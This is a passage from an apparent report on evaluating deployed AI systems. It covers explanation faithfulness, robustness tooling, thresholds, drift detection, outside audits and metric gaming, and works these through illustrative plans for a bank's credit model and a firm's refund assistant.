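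A company could plausibly watch accuracy closely and miss this, but the paper is one author's account of one system, and its figures don't fit together. Transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the total and supposedly accounted for 18 of the 23 percentage points. That is impossible if the 23% refers to all transactions, since 12% of them can contribute at most 12 points. The weekly samples deliberately overrepresented large transactions, so the 23% may be the share of sampled decisions that lacked an adequate explanation, not the share of all the system's decisions.

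Pathak also claims that the failure was predictable six months ahead. At the reported rate of 0.008 a week, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to 0.38 in week 52. It reached only 0.23, which is below the 0.25 limit it supposedly broke. The paper also says that enforcement of Article 13 starts in August 2026, although the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The case is a reason to repeat explanation tests after release, but it is poor evidence for this score or forecast.

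### Tools that nobody updates

Organisations that test for robustness often rely on free software. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 tools, but only five were still active in January 2026. The researchers classed 22 as inactive, and the owner of the other had archived it, making it read-only.

"Inactive" here means that nobody had changed the main version of the code for 180 days. An inactive tool may still work. A small program that carries out one attack may be finished, or developers may be working on a separate copy. CleverHans, a well-known library with more than 6,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, counts as inactive.

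The tool may stop running as the software around it changes, or it may still run but lack newer attacks. Compatibility problems and changes to programming interfaces were common in the projects' maintenance records.

The median time to inactivity, about 41 months, includes the 180 days of waiting. The paper also gives a median of 34.7 months, which is probably the time to the last change because it is almost exactly 180 days shorter. An estimated 92% of projects are still active after one year and 30% after five, so a project still active after one year has about a one-in-three chance of lasting four more.

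A bank that expects to use its credit model for longer than that should keep its own working copy of the tool and the software it needs. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, settings and dependencies with every result. The firm has fewer tools to choose from, since only three of the 28 are for large language models.

### Access, labels and computing

Some obstacles to doing more than this are outside an organisation's control. When a firm builds on a vendor's model, each company needs information that the other has. The firm has its customers' conversations but can't see the model, and the vendor, which knows how it built the model, can't see those customers. Deng and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues' term for this, an "accountability horizon", beyond which a company can't see the decisions that shaped what it bought. This limits explanation tests more than robustness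 tests, most of which need only the system's answers.

Labels are hard to get even with full access. A team that trains its own model can set aside some of the training data as a test set, but a team that builds on a language model usually has to write its test cases from scratch. It may also need specialists, who are expensive and busy, to mark the answers. Every health-care study in Deng and colleagues' review reported that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for developers to share internal data with clinicians. Staff cannot supply the bank's missing labels for the applicants it refused.

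Computing power seems to limit organisations less. Most of the tests described earlier need little of it, apart from those that retrain the model and formal verification of large networks. Still, one of van der Maden and colleagues' participants said that no municipality's hardware could run a language model, and some of Bhatt and colleagues' interviewees found explanations too slow to produce on demand. People's time is usually scarcer than computing power, and one participant admitted that colleagues found marking answers "actually quite boring".

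### Thresholds that nobody has agreed

Thirteen of the 19 participants had trouble defining what to measure or what result would be good enough. One team measured groundedness, which is whether the retrieved documents support the system's answer. It chose this measure because colleagues objected to it least. When a team member asked what they would do if the score was 0.5, the best answer was that they would monitor trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

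In Pathak's account, compliance staff, outside lawyers, technical staff and business managers agreed on a threshold after four weeks of consultation, which is not long for a system used to decide who gets credit.

Teams may also avoid setting a threshold because missing it would oblige them to act. If a firm has committed to answering 97% of refund questions correctly and the vendor's update scores 94%, someone has to delay the update or pay staff to answer the questions. Without a threshold, the same result would only lead to a discussion.

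### Missing skills

More than 120 of the 161 studies found that people responsible for this work lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Explanation tools can make matters worse when untrained people use them. In a 2020 study described by Deng and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use charts from interpretability tools without fully understanding them. The data scientists trusted the charts too much and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour by the model. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 found similar mistakes.

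Having more metrics doesn't help people who don't understand how they differ. Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing which were appropriate, then used the ones they picked to argue that a model was fair. A bank could easily misuse faithfulness metrics in the same way.

Departments also lack the skills to communicate with each other. Engineers have trouble explaining SHAP results to managers and compliance staff, who have trouble turning a policy into instructions that an engineer can follow. A bank may therefore employ a good modeller and a good lawyer and still send poor refusal letters.

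### Results that nobody can act on

In a study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 participants could not reliably turn their results into improvements. Sometimes the result was too vague to act on. One team asked a range of people to try its chatbot, and a young Black woman found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

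In other cases the result was precise but its cause was unclear. Suppose the firm's share of correct refund answers falls from 97% to 93%. The cause could be the firm's instructions, the search software, the help pages or the vendor's model. With three versions of each, and assuming the vendor still offers its older models, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Testing them all on 500 questions would take 40,500 calls. Testing one change at a time would take nine rounds, or 4,500 calls, but can miss a fault that appears only when two parts interact.

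Some participants coped by measuring fewer things. One chose only metrics he could help improve. Another listed outcomes that must not happen, turned each into a requirement and linked every test to one of them. A failed test shows which requirement the system failed to meet, though finding the cause may still take work.

If the results arrive just before a launch, the team may release the product with its known faults and never return to them, as one participant described.

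### Weak incentives

Nearly all the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention a lack of support from the organisation. Product teams set the schedule and budget, and evaluators do what they can within those limits. Engineers who could test the model are usually busy building the next one. Start-ups have the most trouble because they are short of money and time.

Customer demand and regulation reliably attract resources. In some companies, explainability work gained support only once demand from customers was visible. Companies have also created jobs and internal policies because they expected a law. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules may have weakened that motive for a while.

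Regulation can also encourage the wrong kind of effort. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's work on American employers, who responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures. Courts accepted these as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. A bank could respond similarly to a duty to explain, by filing a SHAP chart with every refusal and never checking whether the reasons are right.

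### Outside checks

Outside testers could supply skills that an organisation lacks, and they have less reason to overlook faults. But independent checks are rare, at least for published benchmark results. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but missing details make that hard to check.

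An outside test is not fully independent when the company being tested pays for it. Deng and colleagues note that the company chooses what the evaluators assess and controls the terms. For example, a bank that hires an auditor to test the stability of its explanations may get an honest answer but learn nothing about whether the explanations are faithful. Some companies have set up internal review boards, but these remain rare and often lack clear authority.

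An outside tester also faces some of the same obstacles as the organisation, including missing labels and a vendor's closed model.

### Too little investment or unworkable advice?

One reading of all this is that organisations spend too little. The other is that much of the advice cannot be carried out. Each explains some of the obstacles, depending on the organisation:

| Obstacle | Could the bank remove it by spending more? | Could the firm? |
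|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | It already has access | Only if the vendor agrees |
| No labels | Partly, by lending to some people it would refuse | Mostly, by paying staff to mark answers |
| No agreed threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Missing skills | Yes | Yes |
| Computing cost | Yes, for most tests | Yes, for tests that need only the answers |
| Results with no clear cause | Mostly, since it controls the data and the model | Partly, since the vendor controls the model |

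The first reading has good support. Three of the nine systems in *ComplianceAtlas* had metrics without a threshold, and setting one requires no new research. Teams also release products with faults they have already found. Start-ups do less than large companies, as one would expect if money were the constraint.

More than 100 of the studies in Deng and colleagues' review found guidance too general to apply. In Bughin's survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, organisations had trouble putting published guidelines into practice, largely because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. Most of Microsoft's teams lacked proper evaluation mechanisms, even though the company was not short of money. They might have managed better if Microsoft had given them more time for evaluation.

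Interviews can't settle whether this work deserves more support. Researchers have mostly talked to the people who do it, who have an obvious reason to think it does, and much less often to the executives who turned them down. A tester who says there was no time for a deeper evaluation may be right, but that doesn't show that the evaluation would have been worthwhile. An experiment in which some teams got more time or clearer instructions would be better evidence, but only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments of any kind.

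On balance, underinvestment better explains why organisations lack basics such as thresholds, marked samples of answers and live monitoring. Unworkable advice is the better explanation when an organisation has to show that an explanation is faithful to a model it can't inspect, or that a credit model is accurate for people who never got a loan. The two problems also reinforce each other, because managers have little reason to pay for tests whose results will change nothing, and teams without a budget can't build the tests that would locate a fault.

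More specific guidance would help organisations, but only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a method designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development. In one of them, Bogucka and colleagues worked with developers and compliance specialists to create a template for assessing an AI system's impact. The developers and specialists found that it matched the AI Act's requirements and fitted into their existing work.

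## Choosing measures for a system in operation

A team with 20 staff days a quarter can run only a few of the tests described so far. If it picks whichever tests its software offers, it may learn a lot about the stability of attributions and nothing about whether refused applicants can spot an error in their data. It should start with a decision it needs to make, then choose the measures that would inform it.

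### From a decision to a measure

An organisation can choose its measures in seven steps:

1. Write down the decision that the result will inform, and who will make it.
2. Name the failure that matters most for that decision.
3. List the measures that could detect that failure.
4. Strike out those that the available access, labels or time rule out.
5. Check that the remaining measures detect the failure in this system.
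6. Set a threshold, and the action to take if the system misses it.
7. Record what remains unmeasured.

Teams can easily leave the first step unwritten. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) describes a public-sector machine-learning project in which none of the 17 success criteria had a formal definition and acceptance depended on people's judgment.

The choice of measure for an explanation also depends on what its readers will decide with it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) catalogues what users do with explanations, based on a study with 14 people in medicine and education, and offers the catalogue as a starting point for designing evaluations. The bank would need its own list. A refused applicant might correct a record, pay off a debt and reapply, or complain, while a model reviewer might remove a feature.

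Suppose the bank's head of credit risk has to decide whether to keep the current method of choosing the four reasons in refusal letters. The most serious failure is when a wrong figure causes a refusal and the letter leaves it out. Remove-and-retrain is unsuitable because it tests a different model. Repeated runs are feasible but would miss the failure if every run left out the same figure. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness might detect it, but the bank doesn't know whether they do on its model.

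The bank can test its faithfulness metric on refusals whose cause it knows. It takes 500 applications that the model accepted, changes one figure in each until the model refuses it, and generates the refusal letters. Since nothing else changed, the altered figure caused the refusal, and a good letter should name it. The bank can then check whether the metric gives worse scores to the letters that omit the figure. It may even decide to drop the metric and count those letters instead.

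### Justifying a threshold

A firm can justify an accuracy threshold by the harm it avoids. Suppose a wrong answer about a refund costs the firm £100 on average, staff get 1% of such answers wrong, and a reply from staff costs £2 more than one from the assistant. Staff replies then cost an extra £2 plus an average of £1 for errors, so the assistant is cheaper only if its errors cost less than £3 per question, which means an accuracy above 97%. If a wrong answer costs £50, the break-even accuracy is 95%, and if it costs £200, it is 98%. The firm should also count the customer's losses, or the threshold will be too low.

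This calculation counts every error equally, although wrongly refusing a refund may do more harm than wrongly granting one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which examines accuracy under the EU AI Act, recommends reporting different kinds of error separately, since a combined score hides how much weight each kind received. It also warns that some harms are hard to weigh against each other. A developer of skin cancer detection software could give missed cancers a fixed weight relative to false alarms, but that assumes a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service.

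Another basis is the performance of whatever the system replaces. In the paper's skin-cancer example, software that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks on high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to be as good. The organisation also has to decide whether to compare the system with the average person or the best one.

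An AI system may cause more harm than staff do even if both make errors at the same rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on evaluating legal AI, quotes a representative of pro-bono organisations who called AI tools "confidently wrong" and said that people see them as more reliable. A member of staff who is unsure about a refund can ask a colleague, whereas the assistant may give the customer a wrong answer without any sign of doubt. If a procedure is entirely new, the organisation has nothing to compare it with and has to decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

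Drift alarms are usually based on past variation. The conventional limits can work badly. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. With a limit of 0.2, the population stability index raised false alarms on all 30 days when there were 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100 cases and on fewer than two with 200. Another method almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly all the drift that Singh later introduced. A threshold therefore needs testing on data with a known change as well as on ordinary data.

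The bank could instead set each feature's limit at its highest monthly index in the past 24 ordinary months. If months vary independently, a new ordinary month has a 1 in 25 chance of exceeding that limit. This would produce an average of 1.2 false alarms a month across thirty features, or about one every five months if the bank tracked only the five most influential. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) offers a more exact method for changes in the link between inputs and outcomes. The method repeatedly resamples the training data and refits the model to find the limit that gives a chosen rate of false alarms.

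A result outside the range of past variation is unusual but not necessarily harmful, so it is a better reason to investigate a system than to withdraw it. The baseline also has to stay fixed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when developers of the most advanced models judge risk against a shifting baseline. The assistant's score could decline in the same way. If the firm accepts any update that loses less than 2 points from the previous version, five updates that lose 1.5 points each will take the score from 97% to 89.5%.

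Any threshold needs a rule for unclear results. With 500 independent questions, eight errors or fewer are good evidence that the true accuracy is above 97%, and 23 or more are good evidence that it is below. An assistant with a true accuracy of 98% would make 9 to 22 errors, an unclear result, about two-thirds of the time. The firm should decide in advance whether to accept an update in that case, keep testing or send refund questions to staff.

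### Three published aids

Dembinsky and colleagues classify their 41 groups of explanation metrics by the type of explanation, the desired quality, and how far the test interferes with the system. Types of explanation include feature attributions and explanations in words. The qualities are brevity, plausibility, coverage, fidelity (their term for faithfulness), stability under small changes, consistency between runs, and efficiency. The least intrusive tests inspect only the explanation, while the most intrusive alter the model or require specially built data. They advise starting with the type of explanation and then choosing the qualities that matter, putting fidelity first if in doubt. Tests that alter the model or need special data are mainly for researchers comparing explanation methods.

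These categories quickly narrow the bank's choice. Of the 41 groups, 25 suit feature attributions, and two main groups remain if the bank wants only fidelity tests that alter the input. They differ in whether the tester uses the explanation to choose which features to change. The group that does so draws on 75 publications and includes both deletion and insertion. In the earlier example of the debt recorded twice, deletion put last the same ranking that insertion put first, so the bank still has to make the hardest choice, between measures in the same group. The categories also cover only computed metrics, so a bank that relied on them alone would not check whether applicants understood the letter.

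The review is much less useful to the firm. Only two of the groups have been applied to explanations in words in published work, though the review considers 17 applicable in principle. Its literature search ended in January 2025, before most of the tests of language models' explanations described earlier.

Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend combining several complementary metrics, with different but reasonable settings, and comparing the results with random explanations. The random comparison is easy and informative. Four reasons drawn at random from thirty features would include the planted error 13% of the time, so a method that finds it in 20% of letters is barely better than guessing. Combining metrics is harder, because evaluators still have to decide which one to believe when they conflict. It can also lead teams to run every metric available, and van der Maden and colleagues cite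 earlier work in which teams that distrusted their metrics did so.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, mapped 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. Each entry links a part of the system to an attribute, a measure of that attribute, a hazard and a harm. A hazard is a condition in which an attribute is outside its expected range and could lead to harm. For the refusal letters, the chain might run like this:

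| Link | Refusal letters |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | Software that chooses the reasons |
| Attribute | Whether it picks out the figure that caused the refusal |
| Measure | Share of planted errors that the letters name |
| Hazard | Letters direct applicants to the wrong figure |
| Harm | An applicant loses a loan because of an error she could have corrected |

Writing out the chain shows how far a measure is from the harm, which is usually a long way. Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting them, and few of those included a discussion of thresholds. Apart from a few environmental measures, none tracked a system over time.

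The mapping fits the two examples less well than the chain does. It lists measures of understanding mostly under harms to society at large, but the bank is concerned about an individual losing a loan. Its eleven ethical principles don't include accuracy or robustness, so the firm would find little in it about wrong refund answers.

Rampisela and colleagues offer five questions about a metric's formula: whether some inputs make it impossible to calculate, what its range is, which inputs produce the best and worst scores, how sensitive it is to changes in the input, and whether it duplicates another metric. Suppose the bank uses Jaccard similarity to compare the four reasons from each of two runs. The score can take only five values: 0, 0.14, 0.33, 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.8 therefore requires all four reasons to match, since a single different reason reduces the score to 0.6. The bank would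 do better to report how many of the four reasons match.

These questions take about an hour to answer and can prevent embarrassing mistakes. But a metric can pass all five and still measure the wrong thing, so the planted-error check is also needed.

### Whether everyone should use the same explanation metrics

Seth and Sankarapu call for a common core of metrics for properties such as fidelity and robustness, which organisations can't manipulate by changing the settings. Without it, they argue, an auditor has no basis for rejecting any explanation. A common core would also let a supervisor compare two lenders. No such standard exists yet, according to *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026). One drawn up today would probably consist mostly of computed scores, because they are cheaper than studies with people.

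Others, including Shanklin and colleagues, think the right test depends on what the explanation is for. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) defines five metrics, one for each purpose, that measure how well people perform a task with the explanation. An explanation meant to teach a skill has to improve that skill, while one meant for a person affected by a decision has to suggest effective steps they could take.

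Some evidence suggests that general metrics do not serve these purposes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested explanations based on Shapley values with analysts in high-stakes settings. Standard computed metrics poorly predicted how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. Explanations could also raise confidence without improving accuracy.

Supporters of a common set of measures can reply that judging by purpose lets lenders manipulate the choice of purpose instead of the choice of measure. A bank whose letters do badly at helping applicants could decide, after seeing the results, that the letters were meant to inform its own reviewers. The best counterargument is that a common metric can lead every lender to make the same mistake. Feature ablation, for example, did best on one faithfulness metric in the earlier tests, yet it ignores a debt recorded twice.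 If regulators adopted that metric, every lender would have a reason to switch to feature ablation, and their letters would be comparable but misleading.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes standardising the reporting instead. Its one-page card records a metric's target property, assumptions, known failures and relationship to other metrics, as well as how an explanation method could score well without being better and which metric takes priority if two conflict. Completed cards need checking too. The paper's example, for the deletion test, describes a good result as a "high" score, although a smaller area under the deletion curve is better. The template has no field for a metric's range or direction, so an organisation using it should add the answers to Rampisela and colleagues' questions.

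The most promising solution is to standardise the test for each use. For refusal letters, a credit regulator could specify the reference applicant, the number of reasons and a planted-error test. Lenders could then be compared on a test that suits the letter's purpose, and none could choose its own purpose afterwards. The two sides are already fairly close to this, since Seth and Sankarapu want domain-specific metrics in addition to the core, and Shanklin and colleagues want organisations to publish and justify their choices. A core for every use could still require explanations to score better than random ones, which would exclude some very bad methods but wouldn't identify the best.

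### An illustrative plan for the bank

The figures in this plan and the next are invented. Each team has 20 staff days a quarter, and the tests already exist as software. The bank must decide whether its model can keep making decisions automatically and whether its letters are fit to send.

| Measure | Question | Needs | Frequency | Result and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index for five influential features | Have applicants or data feeds changed? | Logs; 2 days | Monthly | Above the highest of 24 ordinary months: find the cause |
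| Missed payments in the first three months | Does the model underestimate risk? | Repayment records; 1 day | Monthly | 1 point above older loans at the same age: send borderline cases to staff |
| 500 planted errors | Do letters name the figure that caused the refusal? | Model and letter software; 3 days | Quarterly | Over 5% of letters omit it: change how the software chooses reasons |
| 2,000 refusals explained five times | Do reasons depend on the choice of past applicants? | Model; 1 day | Quarterly | Over 10% lose two or more reasons: use more past applicants |
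| Missing and outdated data | Does the model cope with faults? | Old loans; 2 days | Quarterly | Performance falls by 3 points: pause automatic decisions during such faults |
| Income overstated by 10% | Can applicants cheat easily? | Refused applications; 1 day | Quarterly | Over 5% of refusals reversed: check payslips |
| Two officers read 50 refusals | Do any reasons make no sense in lending? | Officers; 2 days | Quarterly | One such reason: investigate the feature |
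| Ten interviews with applicants | Do people misread the letter? | Refused applicants; 5 days | Quarterly | Two misread the same phrase: rewrite it |

This takes 17 days and leaves three for investigating alarms and keeping records. The thresholds reflect the effort each action takes as well as the harm. Two misreadings are enough to justify rewriting a phrase, which takes little work, but sending borderline cases to staff takes a lot of staff time and needs stronger evidence. With 5,000 new loans a month, of which about 3% usually have an early missed payment, chance alone would rarely move that rate by more than half a percentage point.

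The bank has to leave out the experiment on whether explanations improve loan officers' decisions, because its 1,450 working hours would use up the budget for almost ten quarters. The bank should list this question in its record of unmeasured risks, along with the model's accuracy for people it refuses, faults that affect only a few applicants, and frauds more inventive than overstating income.

### An illustrative plan for the firm

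The firm has to decide whether to accept each update from the vendor and which questions the assistant may answer. The plan allows for two updates a quarter.

| Measure | Question | Needs | Frequency | Result and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 reworded refund questions | Is the new version accurate enough? | Known answers; 4 days | Before and after each update | 23 or more errors: staff answer refund questions; 9 to 22: test more |
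| 100 recent conversations | Are there new kinds of failure? | Staff to mark them; 2 days | Monthly | 12 or more wrong, against a usual 6: find the cause |
| 600 cited statements | Do the help pages support the answers? | Judge model and staff checks; 2 days | Quarterly | Over 5% unsupported: revise the instructions |
| 20 attack goals, 300 attempts each | Can a customer misuse the assistant? | Judge model and staff checks; 3 days | Quarterly | One confirmed success: remove the access that allowed it |
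| "Long-standing customer" note added to 20 cases | Does the note affect refunds without the explanation saying so? | 1,200 calls; 1 day | Quarterly | Refund rate moves by over 25 points: hide the note |
| Failed searches and missing orders | Does the assistant invent details? | Test copy of the system; 2 days | Quarterly | One invented detail: pass such cases to staff |
| Repeat contacts about the same refund | Do the answers settle the matter? | Logs; 1 day | Monthly | Above the highest month of the past year: read those conversations |

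The plan uses 15 days. The firm keeps five in reserve, more than the bank does, because it doesn't control when the vendor changes the model. Repeat contacts are a crude measure, since some customers return only because they dislike a correct answer. But they come from real customers and reflect the harm more directly than any test score.

Three experts attacking the assistant for five days would use 15 of the 20 days, so the firm should pay for that separately, perhaps before launch. The firm can't track log probabilities, so it may not notice if the vendor changes something between tests. The firm also won't know whether the assistant's stated reasons are the real ones, except for the influence of the planted note, so it should not tell customers that they are.

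### When to change the system instead

More measurement is worthwhile only if some plausible result would change the decision. For example, a bank can skip a test of overstated income if it would check payslips whatever the result.

A simpler model can remove the need for several tests. Dembinsky and colleagues pass on other researchers' advice to train a directly readable model on the same data and consider using it if it performs about as well. The bank could compare its decision trees with a points-based scorecard on last year's loans. If the scorecard ranks applicants almost as well, the bank could use it instead. Staff could then see each factor's contribution directly, and the bank would no longer need to test whether an approximation matches the model. It would still have to choose a reference applicant, because the two methods in the commentary on Regulation B can give different reasons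 even for a scorecard.

Human review helps most when people can recognise a mistake, so it suits refund answers. A loan officer can spot an impossible income but not a future default, so reviewing every loan may add cost without improving accuracy much. The bank should send officers the cases where they have something to check, such as a mismatch between the application and the credit bureau's records.

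Narrowing a system's use is often the cheapest remedy for rare and serious failures. The firm would need thousands of failed attacks to show that attackers are unlikely to extract another customer's address. If it instead gives the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's record, the assistant has no other address to reveal. The assistant could also explain the refund policy and leave exceptions to staff. These limits make the assistant less useful, but the firm can widen its role later if the results justify it.

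### Metrics that become targets

A metric loses value when people work to improve the score itself, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who confuse a metric with the quality it represents can no longer ask whether the metric is appropriate. If the firm rewarded its developers for the share of the assistant's statements supported by the help pages, they could raise that share by making the assistant copy sentences from those pages, whether or not the sentences answer the question. The bank's developers could make repeated explanations agree perfectly by fixing the random seed.

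The problem can also arise without any incentive to cheat. Dembinsky and colleagues note that some methods for producing counterfactuals search for the smallest plausible change to the input. Scoring their output on the size and plausibility of the change only confirms that the search worked.

Organisations can slow this decline by keeping some test cases from the developers, replacing them regularly, and using one set of measures to improve a system and another to approve it. They should also watch an outcome that is harder for the developers to influence. If the share of supported statements rises from 94% to 99% but just as many customers come back about the same refund, the firm should stop using that share as a target and read some of the conversations.
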